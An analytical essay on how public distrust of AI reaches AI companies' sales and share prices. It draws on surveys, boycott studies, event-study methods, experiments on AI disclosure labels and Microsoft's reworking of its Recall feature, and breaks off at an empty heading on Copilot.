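# Public perception and consumer trust as a constraint on AI companies' brands and shareholder value

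## How public opinion can reach a company's share price

Americans increasingly use AI products but largely doubt the companies that sell them. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), based on a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey, found that about half of US adults say they use chatbots and about six in ten lack confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026) found that trust in the AI industry peaked in October 2025 and then slipped, while reported use kept rising.

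Chatbots are programs, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. An AI developer is a company that builds and sells AI models, or products based on its own models. An AI adopter is a company, such as an airline or a retailer, that uses AI in its service or advertising. Shareholders in both kinds of company want to know whether public hostility costs them money. Researchers studied the same question in other industries before chatbots existed, and some of the clearest measurements come from studies of canned beans, light beer and electric cars.

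### Trust, brand equity and reputational risk

Consumer trust is a customer's willingness to rely on a company or product when it could let them down. Someone who pastes a tenancy agreement into a chatbot and signs it based on the summary is trusting the chatbot. Brand equity is the extra sales or higher price a product earns because of its name. If two apps run on the same model and the one with the famous name can charge five dollars more a month, those five dollars are brand equity. A customer can trust the famous app so little that they check every answer, and still renew their subscription at the higher price.

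Reputational risk is the chance that a company's income will fall or its costs will rise because the public thinks less of it. The American retailer Target warned investors that its reputation and competitive position could suffer if its use of generative AI (AI that produces text or images) became controversial. Ragan's *More companies see new risks to reputation from AI* quotes this warning and reports that 191 companies in the S&P 500 disclosed a reputational risk from AI in 2025, up from 31 in 2023.

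Bank supervisors worked with a similar idea for years. The US Federal Reserve's examination manual, which RMA's *Reputation Risk Management Framework* (2022) quotes, refers to negative publicity, "whether true or not", that causes a loss of customers, costly litigation or a fall in revenue. A false story can cost a company as much as a true one. In June 2025 the Federal Reserve Board (2025) dropped reputational risk from its bank examinations and began to replace references to it, where appropriate, with more specific discussions of financial risk. The National Law Review reports that the Board has since proposed to write the change into its regulations. Whether or not the decision was right for banks, it points to a weakness in the concept, since a claim of reputational harm means little until someone can name the income that would fall or the cost that would rise.

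### From opinion to value, link by link

Public opinion affects a company's share price only if several things happen in turn. People notice what the company has done, their attitude to it changes, and they behave differently. The company's income then falls or its costs rise, investors lower their estimate of its value, and managers respond. The process can stop at any of these steps.

Gottfried and colleagues found that 96% of US adults know at least a little about AI, and roughly nine in ten have heard at least a little about chatbots. Public awareness of individual companies is less certain. While 44% of adults use ChatGPT, only about one in ten or fewer use Grok, Claude or Character.ai. News about the company behind a less popular chatbot may never reach the people who could act on it, or may lead them to think worse of AI in general rather than of that company.

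People who do notice may disagree about what they have seen. Elon Musk, chief executive of the carmaker Tesla, bought the social network Twitter in October 2022 and in 2025 led the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, the Department of Government Efficiency. *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues, 2025) cites NBC polls in which the share of Democrats with a negative view of Musk rose from 28% to 92% between August 2021 and March 2025, while the share of Republicans with a positive view rose from 30% to 75%. The effect of such a split on a company depends on which side its customers are on.

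People whose opinion of a company worsens may keep buying from it out of habit or for lack of an alternative. MPR News' *Bud Light sales dip after trans promotion* (2023) reports that the marketing researcher Jura Liaukonyte studied a boycott of the food company Goya and found it most effective for products such as beans, which shoppers could easily swap for another brand's, and weaker for Goya's adobo seasoning. Customers have especially little reason to switch when they distrust the whole industry. Laughlin found that some 60% of the AI brands Morning Consult tracks fall in the most distrusted quarter of its list of more than 3,000 brands, so a customer who leaves one of them over trust may well choose another from the same quarter. People also keep buying from industries they dislike. According to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*, most Britons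 have a negative opinion of AI firms, but tobacco and gambling firms, which still have customers, are far more unpopular.

Distrust may also keep people from becoming customers in the first place. About half of US adults do not use chatbots, and roughly seven in ten of those non-users think they are unlikely to start within a year. Gottfried and colleagues found that six in ten non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason, ahead of worries about privacy and accuracy. Where distrust does keep them away, the company loses potential growth, which is far harder to see than cancellations or a drop in sales.

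An AI company can lose users without losing income. When someone deletes a free app, the company loses no subscription fee and may even save the cost of running the model for them. Public opinion affects an AI developer less directly if it earns its money from other businesses. A bank's purchasing department, for example, compares price, accuracy and security, and may not mind that the public dislikes the supplier until the bank's own customers start to object.

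Investors care about how long the damage will last, and may decide that it will pass. Managers can act without waiting for investors. They can withdraw a feature because of angry posts alone, before the company has lost any sales, or they can hold out. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla investors pleaded with Musk early in 2025 to step back from his government post and attend to the company. Goya's chief executive had less to fear from investors because the firm is a private family business with no outside shareholders.

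### Costs that do not come from lost customers

The opinions of people who aren't customers can also cost a company money, because legislators answer to all voters, including those who have never used a chatbot. About two-thirds of US adults in the Pew survey think AI is advancing too fast, which gives politicians some reason to slow it down even when sales are strong. New rules can then raise costs for companies whose customers are satisfied.

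Public opinion can also affect a company through lawsuits and planning decisions. IRMI's *reputational risk*, an entry in an insurance glossary, notes that a tarnished brand can sway jurors and the local officials who decide on a company's expansion and new construction. Jurors in a case against an AI company would come from a population in which only 27% trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). Local officials' decisions matter to AI developers because they need data centres, the buildings that house the computers their models run on. People can influence these outcomes without being customers, whether as jurors or as neighbours who object at a planning meeting.

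A company with a bad reputation may also have to pay engineers more to join it, or lose them to other employers. A company that depends on advertising can lose advertisers even if it keeps its audience, because brands do not want their adverts to appear next to a scandal. Most of these routes are slower than a boycott. Some, especially a refused building permit, limit how fast a company can grow, and most of a young industry's value lies in its growth.

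### What people say and what they do

Polls record stated attitudes, which are what people say they feel or intend to do. Observed behaviour is what people are recorded doing, such as buying, cancelling or uninstalling. Pew's figure for chatbot use belongs with stated attitudes because respondents reported their own use. A company's log-in and payment records would be observed behaviour.

The boycott of Goya shows that posts and headlines can mislead about both the direction and the size of a change in sales. In July 2020 Goya's chief executive, Robert Unanue, praised President Trump at the White House. Many Latino leaders called for a boycott, and Trump's supporters answered with a "buycott", a campaign to buy more. News outlets ran over 1,500 stories with Goya in the headline, of which 18 mentioned the buycott, according to Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company’s Bottom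 Line?* (2023). *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Tuchman, Liaukonyte and Zhu, 2022) examined the shopping records of 33,486 households that had bought Goya products and found that sales rose by 22%. They rose by 56.4% in heavily Republican counties, and Latino shoppers, Goya's core customers, did not significantly reduce their purchases. The increase disappeared within three weeks.

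Part of the explanation is that only 7% of American households bought Goya regularly and could therefore stop, while any shopper could buy a can in support. Anna Tuchman, one of the researchers, also points out that nobody knows which brand of beans a family buys, and she expects boycotts and buycotts to have larger effects on visible products such as cars. Chatbots seem more like beans in this respect. Spotify may be a closer comparison, because it is a digital subscription that people use out of habit. Tuchman found that its subscriber numbers kept growing despite a boycott.

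Tesla is the best evidence on the other side. Gillingham and colleagues compared monthly new vehicle registrations across US counties and found that the trend in Tesla's sales changed in Democratic counties after Musk bought Twitter. They estimate that without what they call the Musk partisan effect, Tesla would have sold between 1 and 1.26 million more vehicles in the United States from October 2022 to April 2025. The lost sales went almost one for one to other electric and hybrid vehicles. No buycott made up for them, and a separate survey that the researchers cite found that Musk's public persona had reduced Democrats' support for Tesla without raising Republicans'. That makes sense, because a car costs too much to buy as a gesture of support.

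The direction of the effect seems to me much more certain than its size. Industry analysts interviewed for Axios' *Musk's political foray cost Tesla huge sales, Yale study finds* (2025) were sceptical of the estimate. Their doubt is understandable, because the estimated lost sales equal 67% to 83% of Tesla's actual sales, so the company would have had to sell at least 2.5 million vehicles instead of about 1.5 million. Tesla also had an ageing range and growing competition in those years. Comparing counties removes such causes only if they affected Democratic and Republican areas alike. The simplest version of the test failed this condition, because Democratic counties had been warming to Tesla faster than the rest before October 2022. The researchers addressed this with two calculations. One assumes that the earlier trend would have continued in a straight line. The other compares Teslas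 with rival electric and hybrid vehicles, and assumes that, without politics, preferences between them would have shifted in the same way among Democrats and Republicans. The two results are close, but if the early enthusiasm in Democratic areas was about to fade anyway, the straight-line estimate is too high.

### A short loss and a lasting one

How much a given loss of customers takes off a company's value depends mostly on how long it lasts. An invented company makes the point. It will produce 100 in cash for its owners next year, in millions of dollars, say, and that sum will grow by 5% a year for ever. Investors discount future money at 10% a year, meaning that 110 next year is worth 100 to them today. Adding up all the future years gives a simple formula:

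value = next year's cash flow / (discount rate − growth rate) = 100 / (0.10 − 0.05) = 2,000

Suppose 5% of customers boycott the company, which costs it 5 in the first year, and then all of them come back. The present value of the loss is 5/1.10, or about 4.5, roughly 0.2% of the company's value. If those customers never return and cash flow is 5% lower every year, the value falls by 5%, to 1,900.

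Now suppose that no customers leave, but distrust slows the arrival of new ones, so growth is permanently 4% instead of 5%. The value becomes 100/(0.10 − 0.04), or about 1,667, a fall of 17%. Next year's cash flow is still 100, so the accounts would look normal at first. Even a slowdown that ended after five years would lower the value by about 4%, many times the loss from the boycott, because about four-fifths of this company's value comes from cash it will earn after the fifth year.

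Real investors have to guess which of these cases they are in, and early on the cases look alike. In April 2023, conservatives in the United States called for a boycott of Bud Light after the beer brand ran a promotion with a transgender influencer. Liaukonyte told MPR News at the time that earlier boycotts had faded within two to three weeks, though she recognized that the ease of switching to another beer might hurt Bud Light. It did hurt the brand, and a year later sales had still not recovered. *The Bud Light “Brand Divorce” Part 4*, from the Marketing Accountability Standards Board, argues that "boycott" was the wrong word because customers' loss of preference for the brand had become relatively permanent.

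### Measuring the effect on a share price

A share can fall on the day of a scandal because the whole market fell. An event study is a method that removes the market's part and measures what remains in the days around a piece of news. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, sets out the usual form:

abnormal return = actual return − (alpha + beta × market return)

The return is the percentage change in price over a day. Beta is how many percentage points the share usually moves when the market moves by one, and alpha is the share's usual return on a day when the market doesn't move. The researcher estimates both from a period before the news, such as the previous 120 days, and leaves out the days of the event so that they don't skew the estimates. Suppose a share has an alpha of zero and a beta of 1.2. If the market falls by 1% and the share by 4%, the market accounts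 for 1.2 points of the fall and the abnormal return is −2.8%. The researcher adds up the abnormal returns over several days because some news leaks early and some comes out after trading closes.

Correcting for market movements can make a large difference to the estimated loss. In the month after the Bud Light promotion, shares in its owner, AB InBev, fell by 3.1%, a loss of about $4.3 billion, while a benchmark rose by 2.3%. The Marketing Accountability Standards Board calculated that the loss relative to that benchmark was $7.5 billion. It used a rough version of the method, with alpha fixed at zero and beta at one. MacKinlay advises researchers to use this version only when they have to.

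This case also involves a single company in a single month, where the method is weakest. MacKinlay illustrates the method with 600 earnings announcements by 30 large American companies. The 238 announcements that brought bad news had an average abnormal return of −0.68% on the day, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an average) of about 0.10 points. The effect is clear when averaged over 238 cases. But a standard error of that size implies that a single company's abnormal return typically varied by about 1.5 points up or down on such a day for reasons of its own. A single share would therefore have to fall about 3% more than expected before the usual test could distinguish the fall from chance. The test would not detect an ordinary piece of bad news, and a more volatile share would have to fall even further.

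Courts still often want an answer about a single company, so lawyers and economists have examined how well event studies work in such cases. *Valid Inference in Single-Firm, Single-Event Studies* tried the standard test on American share data from 2000 to 2007 and found that it performs poorly, both raising false alarms and missing real effects. It proposes ranking the day's abnormal return against the same share's abnormal returns on ordinary days before the event. With 100 such days, a researcher would check whether the fall is among the five worst.

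Ranking does not remove the effect of other news on the same day. In a study of hundreds of companies, unrelated events such as lawsuits and good sales reports cancel out, but in a study of one company they do not. Brav and Heaton add in *Event Studies in Securities Litigation* that when researchers do detect an effect in a single company, their estimate tends to be too large. Only a big fall passes the test, and chance or unrelated bad news makes a big fall more likely.

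An event study also needs a share price, which rules out private firms such as Goya, and a date, such as the day of a chatbot's public blunder. Distrust that builds up over several years has no such date. If investors trimmed their growth forecasts a little every month because of it, no single day's abnormal return would show it.

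## What the label "AI" does to sales: the experiments

Experiments can measure the effect of distrust without relying on share prices or the date of an event. A researcher compares how two groups of shoppers respond to the same product, labelled as AI for only one group. If the researcher assigns shoppers at random, a clear difference between large groups must come from the label. Most of these experiments concern AI adopters such as shops and advertisers, and they test people's reaction to AI in general. They show whether doubts about AI can stop someone from buying, but not how much a scandal would cost a particular AI developer.

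### Asking people what they would buy

In 2024 Mesut Cicek and Dogan Gursoy of Washington State University and Lu Lu of Temple University published a set of experiments with more than 1,000 American adults. In one, two groups read descriptions of a smart television that were identical except that one included the term "artificial intelligence". The people who read that version said they were less likely to buy the television. The researchers found the same result in all eight categories of products and services they tested, according to Washington State's announcement, *Using the term 'artificial intelligence' in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions* (2024).

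Participants who saw the term "AI" also reported less emotional trust, which is roughly how comfortable they felt about relying on the product. The researchers think this explains the drop in purchase intentions. The effect was larger for products people are nervous about buying, such as expensive electronics, medical devices and financial services.

Rogelberg (2024), in *‘Why do I need AI in my coffee maker?’*, describes a slightly different comparison, between products called "AI-powered" and products called "high tech". The term "high tech" may itself make a vacuum cleaner more attractive, in which case the gap between the two terms overstates how many buyers a company would lose by mentioning AI instead of saying nothing.

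All of these results are stated attitudes. Participants read a short description with little to distract them from the term, while a shopper in a store also considers price, screen size and rival models. The study gives good evidence that the words "artificial intelligence" made products less appealing to Americans in 2024, but it doesn't show how many sales a company would lose by using them.

### Car buyers and AI-labelled summaries

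*When AI Disclosure Backfires*, by Choi, Ghose and colleagues, reports a harder test, because the researchers could see who bought. The experiment included 152,634 users of a car-sales site in Asia between November 2024 and August 2025. The cars cost about $62,000 on average. Buyers normally start on a car's page, then ask for a consultation with a dealer, and only then decide whether to buy.

The experiment varied how the site summarised other customers' reviews. One group of users saw no summary. The other six groups saw either a balanced summary, which listed strengths and weaknesses, or a summary with strengths only. Each kind came with no label, the label "Human Editor-Generated" or the label "AI-Generated". A balanced summary might praise a car's roomy interior and warn that the car costs a lot to maintain and is hard to park. The label described the summary and did not suggest that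 the car itself used AI.

| Review summary | Label | Users | Dealer appointments (% of user–car pairs) | Purchases | Purchases per 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 21,153 | 2.49 | 60 | 2.8 |
| Balanced | None | 21,722 | 2.51 | 70 | 3.2 |
| Balanced | Human | 21,807 | 2.41 | 97 | 4.4 |
| Balanced | AI | 22,571 | 2.97 | 38 | 1.7 |
| Positive-only | None | 21,830 | 2.70 | 85 | 3.9 |
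| Positive-only | Human | 21,824 | 2.70 | 110 | 5.0 |
| Positive-only | AI | 21,727 | 2.47 | 87 | 4.0 |

Adding the AI label to a balanced summary raised dealer appointments from 2.51% to 2.97% and lowered purchases from 0.10% to 0.05%. These percentages are shares of user-car pairs, and the average user looked at slightly more than three cars. Purchases per thousand users fell from 3.2 to 1.7. Choi and colleagues call this combination of more appointments and fewer purchases the "AI disclosure paradox".

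With positive-only summaries, the AI label lowered appointments from 2.70% to 2.47% and made almost no difference to purchases, with 87 against 85. Choi and colleagues describe the label as boosting purchases in this case, but that is true only in comparison with the AI-labelled balanced summary, which was followed by unusually few car purchases. The human label was associated with more purchases for both kinds of summary and hardly changed the number of appointments.

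The paradox rests on 70 purchases in one group and 38 in another. If the label had no effect, a gap this large between two given groups would arise by chance about once in a thousand times. But seven groups form 21 possible pairs, and the researchers highlighted one that stood out. Allowing for all 21 pairs raises the probability to about 2%, so the label probably reduced purchases. The size of the reduction is much less certain, since the counts are consistent with a fall of anywhere from a fifth to two-thirds. The halving may well be an overestimate, for the same reason that event studies of a single company tend to overstate the effects they detect.

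#### Does the authors' explanation fit?

Choi and colleagues think shoppers find an AI's whole summary more credible because they believe the AI has worked systematically through many reviews. The strengths then make a car worth a visit to the dealer, where the shopper can ask about the weaknesses. When the shopper is about to spend $62,000, the weaknesses weigh more heavily, because people tend to mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. By this explanation, the label hurts sales because people trust the AI, which is the opposite of what Cicek and colleagues found.

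Some of the results fit this explanation. If the label makes weaknesses more alarming, it should not reduce purchases of cars whose summaries mention only positives, and those purchases did not fall. The effect on balanced summaries was also stronger for cars with more reviews, where shoppers had more reason to think that the AI had seen something they had not. However, this last result comes from dividing a group with 38 purchases into smaller groups.

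The appointments for positive-only summaries don't fit the idea that the AI label makes a summary more credible. If the label made praise more credible, it should have brought more people to the dealers, but it brought fewer. Shoppers may suspect an AI summary that contains only praise, but that is an extra assumption, and it would mean the label doesn't make the whole summary more credible. Distrust of AI summaries would explain the appointments at least as well. Someone who doubts a balanced AI summary might go to a dealer to check it, while someone who doubts an AI's praise might not bother. It is harder to explain by distrust why buyers who saw the AI-labelled balanced summary bought less than buyers who saw no summary. The experiment recorded clicks, consultations and purchases but not beliefs, so its results can't show which explanation is right.

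The number of cars sold fell along with the share of appointments that ended in a sale. If the label had only attracted extra visitors who were never serious about buying, the share would have fallen but the number of cars sold would not.

David Holtz of Columbia Business School, who discloses that he is a paid visiting researcher at OpenAI, discussed the experiment at a Federal Trade Commission conference in March 2026. Holtz (2026), in *Generative AI as a market intermediary*, praises the experiment's length and scale but doubts that the paradox is a general effect, because it fits only a couple of the groups. He also raises the problem of multiple comparisons and asks whether the analysis should allow for similarities between results for the same car. He suggests estimating the effect of each feature, such as the AI label or the positive-only wording, instead of comparing the groups one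 at a time.

Pooling the balanced and positive-only summaries gives a rough estimate of the AI label's overall effect. Users who saw the label made 125 purchases, while a slightly smaller number of users who saw no label made 155. That is a fall of about a fifth, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in twenty. The label seems to work differently on the two kinds of summary, and pooling hides any such difference. Still, the pooled figure is a more cautious estimate of how much an AI label would reduce purchases on a site that uses both kinds.

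### Sales calls, adverts and crowdfunding

An older field experiment found a far larger loss. Xueming Luo and three colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to receive sales calls from either a chatbot or a human worker. *Machines vs. Humans* (2019) reports that chatbots that did not disclose they were machines sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot disclosed this at the start of the call, purchase rates fell by more than 79.7%. INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* attributes the slow spread of such chatbots to customer pushback.

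The same chatbot sold well when customers did not know what it was, so poor service cannot explain the drop in sales. Customers who knew were curt, ended the call sooner and thought the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The drop was smaller among customers with some experience of AI, which is a reason not to apply the figure to 2026, when far more people are used to talking to machines. A sales call is also an unusual setting, because the customer did not ask for it and learning that the caller is a machine gives them a polite excuse to hang up.

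Adverts show a similar but smaller loss when labelled as AI-made. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* describes research by Anindya Ghose, who also worked on the car experiment, with Hyesoo Lee and two colleagues at Emory University. Adverts made entirely by generative AI drew up to 19% more clicks than adverts by human experts, but telling people that AI had made an advert cut clicks by 31.5%. The Decoder reports that the 31.5% figure comes from a field test. If both figures applied to the same advert, the labelled AI version would get about 18% fewer clicks than the human one (1.19 × 0.685 ≈ 0.82). An advertiser might still choose it if it were cheap enough to make. Fewer clicks may not mean fewer sales, because a click is several steps away from a sale and the car site's appointments and purchases moved in opposite directions.

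The finding is already part of the debate over regulation. MediaPost reports that the advertising trade body IAB cites the 31.5% figure in its guidance, which recommends labels only where AI use could mislead consumers. Advertisers have an obvious interest in limiting labels, though the downside they cite appears to be real.

On Kickstarter, the public pledges real money to creative projects before they exist. Since 29 August 2023, the site has required creators to state whether and how they used AI. *How to Disclose?* (Wang and Liang, 2026) compared 35,832 projects from the year before the rule and the year after it. It used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change among all other projects from the change among AI-related ones. The method assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the rule, as they had before it. After the rule, AI-related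 projects raised 39.8% less money and attracted 23.9% fewer backers than the comparison predicts.

These projects were not randomly assigned, so the estimated effect of the rule includes the effects of anything else that happened to AI projects after August 2023. Backers may have tired of them, or many hasty projects may have lowered the average quality. Most of the projects behind the 39.8% figure also seem to have displayed no label. Wang and Liang identified some 5,300 AI-related projects by searching descriptions for about 130 keywords. If these made up a steady share of all projects, about 3,000 of them ended after the rule took effect, yet only 1,220 projects carried a disclosure. Unless the label did enormous damage to the minority that carried it, much of the fall had another cause.

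### Studies in which the label did no harm

Other recent experiments found no loss. The research company MediaScience showed video adverts to 900 Americans with one of four AI labels or with none. EMARKETER's *AI in ads isn’t the problem for most consumers* reports that none of the labels significantly reduced viewers' liking for the advert, their attitude to the brand or their choice of it. These viewers were taking part in a study and could not scroll past the adverts, whereas the New York University test measured clicks from people who were busy with something else. A label may reduce the attention an advert gets without changing the opinions of people who do watch it.

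*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), a study outside shopping, similarly found no significant drop in how persuasive messages were when they were labeled as AI-generated. The result held for readers with more and less knowledge and experience.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) is the closest test for an AI developer because it put labels on a chatbot, one that flattered its users and agreed with them too readily. A basic notice that people were dealing with an AI did not change their trust in the chatbot or how likely they said they were to return. Warnings about the flattery lowered both slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers differ). The basic notice probably had no effect because people who open a chatbot already know that it is AI, while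 people who answer a sales call may not.

A label can also raise expectations. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) tested AI as a placebo by telling people that a tool had AI assistance. People expected to perform better with the tool, but their performance did not improve, and they found it no easier to use. The label might win a seller a first purchase but not a second, though the study did not test this.

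*Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) found that people were more willing to buy from companies that used an AI, rather than a person, to make sure that moral rules were followed. Among 396 participants, average purchase intentions were 5.14 with the AI and 4.64 with the person for products that raised few moral concerns, and 4.86 and 4.48 for products that raised more. Participants' existing attitudes to AI did not change the result. Like the Washington State University study, this one measured intentions rather than actual purchases, but its result was in the opposite direction.

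*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports seven randomised experiments at a large international online retailer in 2023 and 2024. A chatbot that answered questions before a purchase raised sales by 16.3% compared with no live help. AI-improved search and AI-written product descriptions added 2% to 3%, while AI in the retailer's advertising made no detectable difference. Returns did not rise and ratings did not fall. The experiments did not test an AI label, so they do not show how much of the gain would remain if the retailer used one. They do show that a retailer can have a good commercial reason to use AI even if its customers dislike the term.

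### A label that vouches for the product

A label can also rate how trustworthy an AI product is. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, tested a traffic-light label that showed how well a product met the European Commission's seven criteria for trustworthy AI. Her 100 participants in Germany and Austria looked at invented brands of smart fridge and voice assistant. A greener light raised their trust in a product, their intention to use it and the price they were willing to pay.

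The light raised the price people would pay for a product but did not change their opinion of the brand, so it added nothing to brand equity. Pfeuffer points out that people saw each brand with its label only once, which is rarely enough to change how they feel about a brand, so repeated exposure might do more. If it doesn't, a company would have to earn a good light for each new product, and a rival with the same light could charge the same premium.

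People rated products without a light about the same as products with a yellow one. That gives the makers of untrustworthy products a reason to avoid a voluntary scheme, since their products would be rated higher with no light than with a red one. Pfeuffer argues for compulsory labels partly because of this result. But her participants were judging imaginary products with imaginary money, and they had just read an explanation of the criteria. Real shoppers would first have to notice the light and believe whoever awarded it.

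### When a label costs sales

AI labels seem to put buyers off more when the stakes are high. Cicek and colleagues found a larger effect for risky products, and the experiments with the clearest loss of actual purchases involved expensive cars and financial services. But labels also reduced clicks on adverts, where a person risks almost nothing, so stakes cannot be the whole explanation. The ease of walking away may matter as much, since a person can easily ignore an advert or hang up on a salesman and find something similar elsewhere, just as Goya's customers could buy another brand of beans.

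The timing of the disclosure matters too. Luo and colleagues found that the chatbot lost fewer sales when it identified itself late in the call. Sørensen reports in *AI labels reduce social media engagement* that researchers at Copenhagen Business School found something similar for social media posts in two online experiments with almost 700 people. When AI had only improved a person's post, telling people afterwards reduced the loss of emotional engagement by about 13 percentage points. When AI had made the whole post, waiting did not help, perhaps because people felt deceived. A company that delays the disclosure may keep the sale, but it withholds a fact that some customers would have acted on.

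The label's effect depends heavily on the type of task. In the Copenhagen experiments, the label "AI-generated" lowered emotional engagement by about 46 points for posts that appealed to feelings and by 27 points for informative ones. MediaCat's *AI disclosure* describes eight studies, some with data from Meta, in which disclosure lowered click-through rates by 2.23 percentage points. The effect was stronger for handmade products and weaker when the advert stressed machines' efficiency. People assumed that the advertiser had made little effort and that the product was poor. Wang and Liang found the same suspicion in an online experiment based on real Kickstarter projects. On a seven-point scale, willingness to pledge averaged 1.9 when AI did most of the work and 4.6 when it did little, mainly because participants thought the creator less competent. The experiment had only 69 participants,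 so the exact gap is uncertain. Customers appear to object most when they are paying for a person's skill or feeling, and least when they want speed or impartiality, which may be why an AI that enforces rules did well.

Customers with more experience of AI reacted less negatively to Luo's chatbot, which suggests that the penalty could shrink as more people use AI. But Pfeuffer found that people who knew more about AI reacted more strongly to her lights in both directions, so familiarity may make customers choosier rather than more accepting. Many customers also never notice a label. Michael Wessel, one of the Copenhagen researchers, cites Meta's figures as showing that only about 0.006% of users engaged with its AI labels. People can read a label without clicking on it, but results from experiments that put the label in plain view may not apply to platforms that hide it.

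Some companies might respond by leaving out the word "AI", but the law increasingly prevents this. China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, and the European Union's transparency rules for certain AI content took effect on 2 August 2026. Hiding the use of AI is also commercially risky. *AI-washing* (2025) compared companies that truthfully said they used no AI with companies that falsely said the same. Once participants knew the facts, their average purchase intention was 3.06 for the honest companies and 1.95 for the dishonest ones. Companies that falsely claimed to use AI did not suffer a significant penalty.

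Companies that have to disclose their use of AI can still choose the wording. In Wang and Liang's experiments, a specific account of what the AI did raised willingness to pledge from 3.2 to 4.8 compared with a vague one, while highly enthusiastic wording lowered it from 4.6 to 3.2. Consumers also reacted less negatively when a firm disclosed its own use of AI than when the review platform attached the label, according to research by Daniel Villanova described in Walton College's *Should Businesses Use AI to Respond to Online Reviews?*

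## Microsoft's Recall and Copilot: AI features that users did not ask for

Windows users have less choice about AI than shoppers who can avoid products with an AI label, because Microsoft can add AI features to the computers people already own through an update. It did this repeatedly from 2024 to 2026, mostly under the name Copilot, its brand for AI assistants. Many users complained, and Microsoft delayed, withdrew or renamed several features. Windows Central's *You won*, a January 2026 report on the first signs of retreat, credited users with the change. The evidence that users caused it is good for Recall, a search tool that Microsoft rebuilt before releasing it, and weaker for the Copilot buttons.

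### Recall before its release

On 20 May 2024 Microsoft announced Copilot+ PCs, a class of laptops with a chip that runs AI models on the computer instead of in a data centre. Recall was one of the features that only these laptops would have. According to Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024), Recall regularly saves a picture of the screen, and AI on the laptop analyses the pictures so that the user can search them. Someone who remembers seeing a green jacket online, but not in which shop, could describe the jacket and find the page.

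Privacy specialists objected at once. The BBC's *UK watchdog looking into Microsoft AI taking screenshots* reported that Britain's data protection regulator was asking Microsoft about its safeguards. Kris Shrishak, an adviser on AI and privacy, warned that people might avoid some websites and confidential documents if their computer took a screenshot every few seconds. Recall would not hide passwords or bank details in the screenshots. The lawyer Daniel Tozer asked how the other people on a video call could consent to being recorded.

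Microsoft replied that the screenshots never left the laptop, and that a hacker would need physical access to the machine and would have to unlock it and sign in. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher and former Microsoft employee, got the software running before its release and found that a hacker did not need physical access. He explained in *Stealing everything you’ve ever typed or viewed on your own Windows PC* that Recall read the text in each screenshot and saved it as plain text in a database file in the user's own folder. Encryption protected the file if someone stole the laptop, but Windows decrypts files for a signed-in user, and so also for any malicious program running under that user's account.

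The file took up only about 90 kilobytes for several days of use, so a thief could copy months of someone's reading and writing in seconds. Beaumont tried this on his own laptop with an ordinary data-stealing program. Microsoft's security software detected the program but took more than ten minutes to deal with it, and by then the program had stolen his Recall data. Messages that a user had deleted from WhatsApp or Signal also stayed in the database.

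Beaumont also objected that Microsoft called Recall optional even though it was on by default and buyers had to click through the settings to turn it off. He doubted that more than a tiny share of Windows users needed it. He expected the launch to damage the whole Copilot brand and advised Microsoft to withdraw Recall and rework it.

Microsoft soon did much of that. In June 2024 it announced that Recall would stay off unless the user turned it on. Users would have to prove they were present by face, fingerprint or PIN before searching, and Recall would decrypt the pictures only then. On 13 June, five days before the planned release, Microsoft postponed it and said that volunteer testers would get Recall first. In September, Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) set out a fuller redesign. Recall would process its data in a protected area of memory that other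 programs could not read. A filter would try to leave out passwords and card numbers, and users could remove Recall. An outside security company had tested the design.

Testers received the first preview of Recall in November 2024, according to Pureinfotech's *Windows 11 Recall finally launches for Copilot+ PCs* (2025). The general release followed in April 2025, ten months late.

Microsoft made the main changes to Recall before anyone could buy a laptop with it, so lost sales cannot explain them. It wrote in June 2024 that it had heard "a clear signal" even before customers had the feature. This is strong evidence that criticism alone can change a product. But the critics had identified a security fault that other experts could check, and a regulator was also asking questions. General hostility to AI might have achieved much less.

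The new default suggests that Microsoft was responding to the demand for choice as well as to the security fault, since better encryption would have addressed Beaumont's technical findings even if Recall had stayed on for everyone. Turning it off by default also meant giving up most of the users who never change a setting, a real drawback for a company that wants people to try its AI.

The redesign did not make Recall popular. Windows Central's unnamed sources said in January 2026 that Microsoft considered Recall a failure in its current form and wanted to develop the idea further. The security dispute also continued. The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster* reports that a researcher who had broken the first version got data out of the new one with an ordinary Windows login, and that Microsoft regards this as the feature working as designed. Fewer than 10%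 of Windows 11 computers could run Recall, so most of the people who disliked it had no opportunity to use or abandon it.

By October 2026 Microsoft was testing a milder alternative to Recall. Huculak (2026), in *Microsoft’s Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs*, describes an app that saves only what the user selects instead of recording the screen automatically. That removes the main privacy objection, but it may not create any demand. TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall* quoted someone who had never "wanted a tool like Recall" and did not want the milder version either.

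### Copilot in Windows, added and removed

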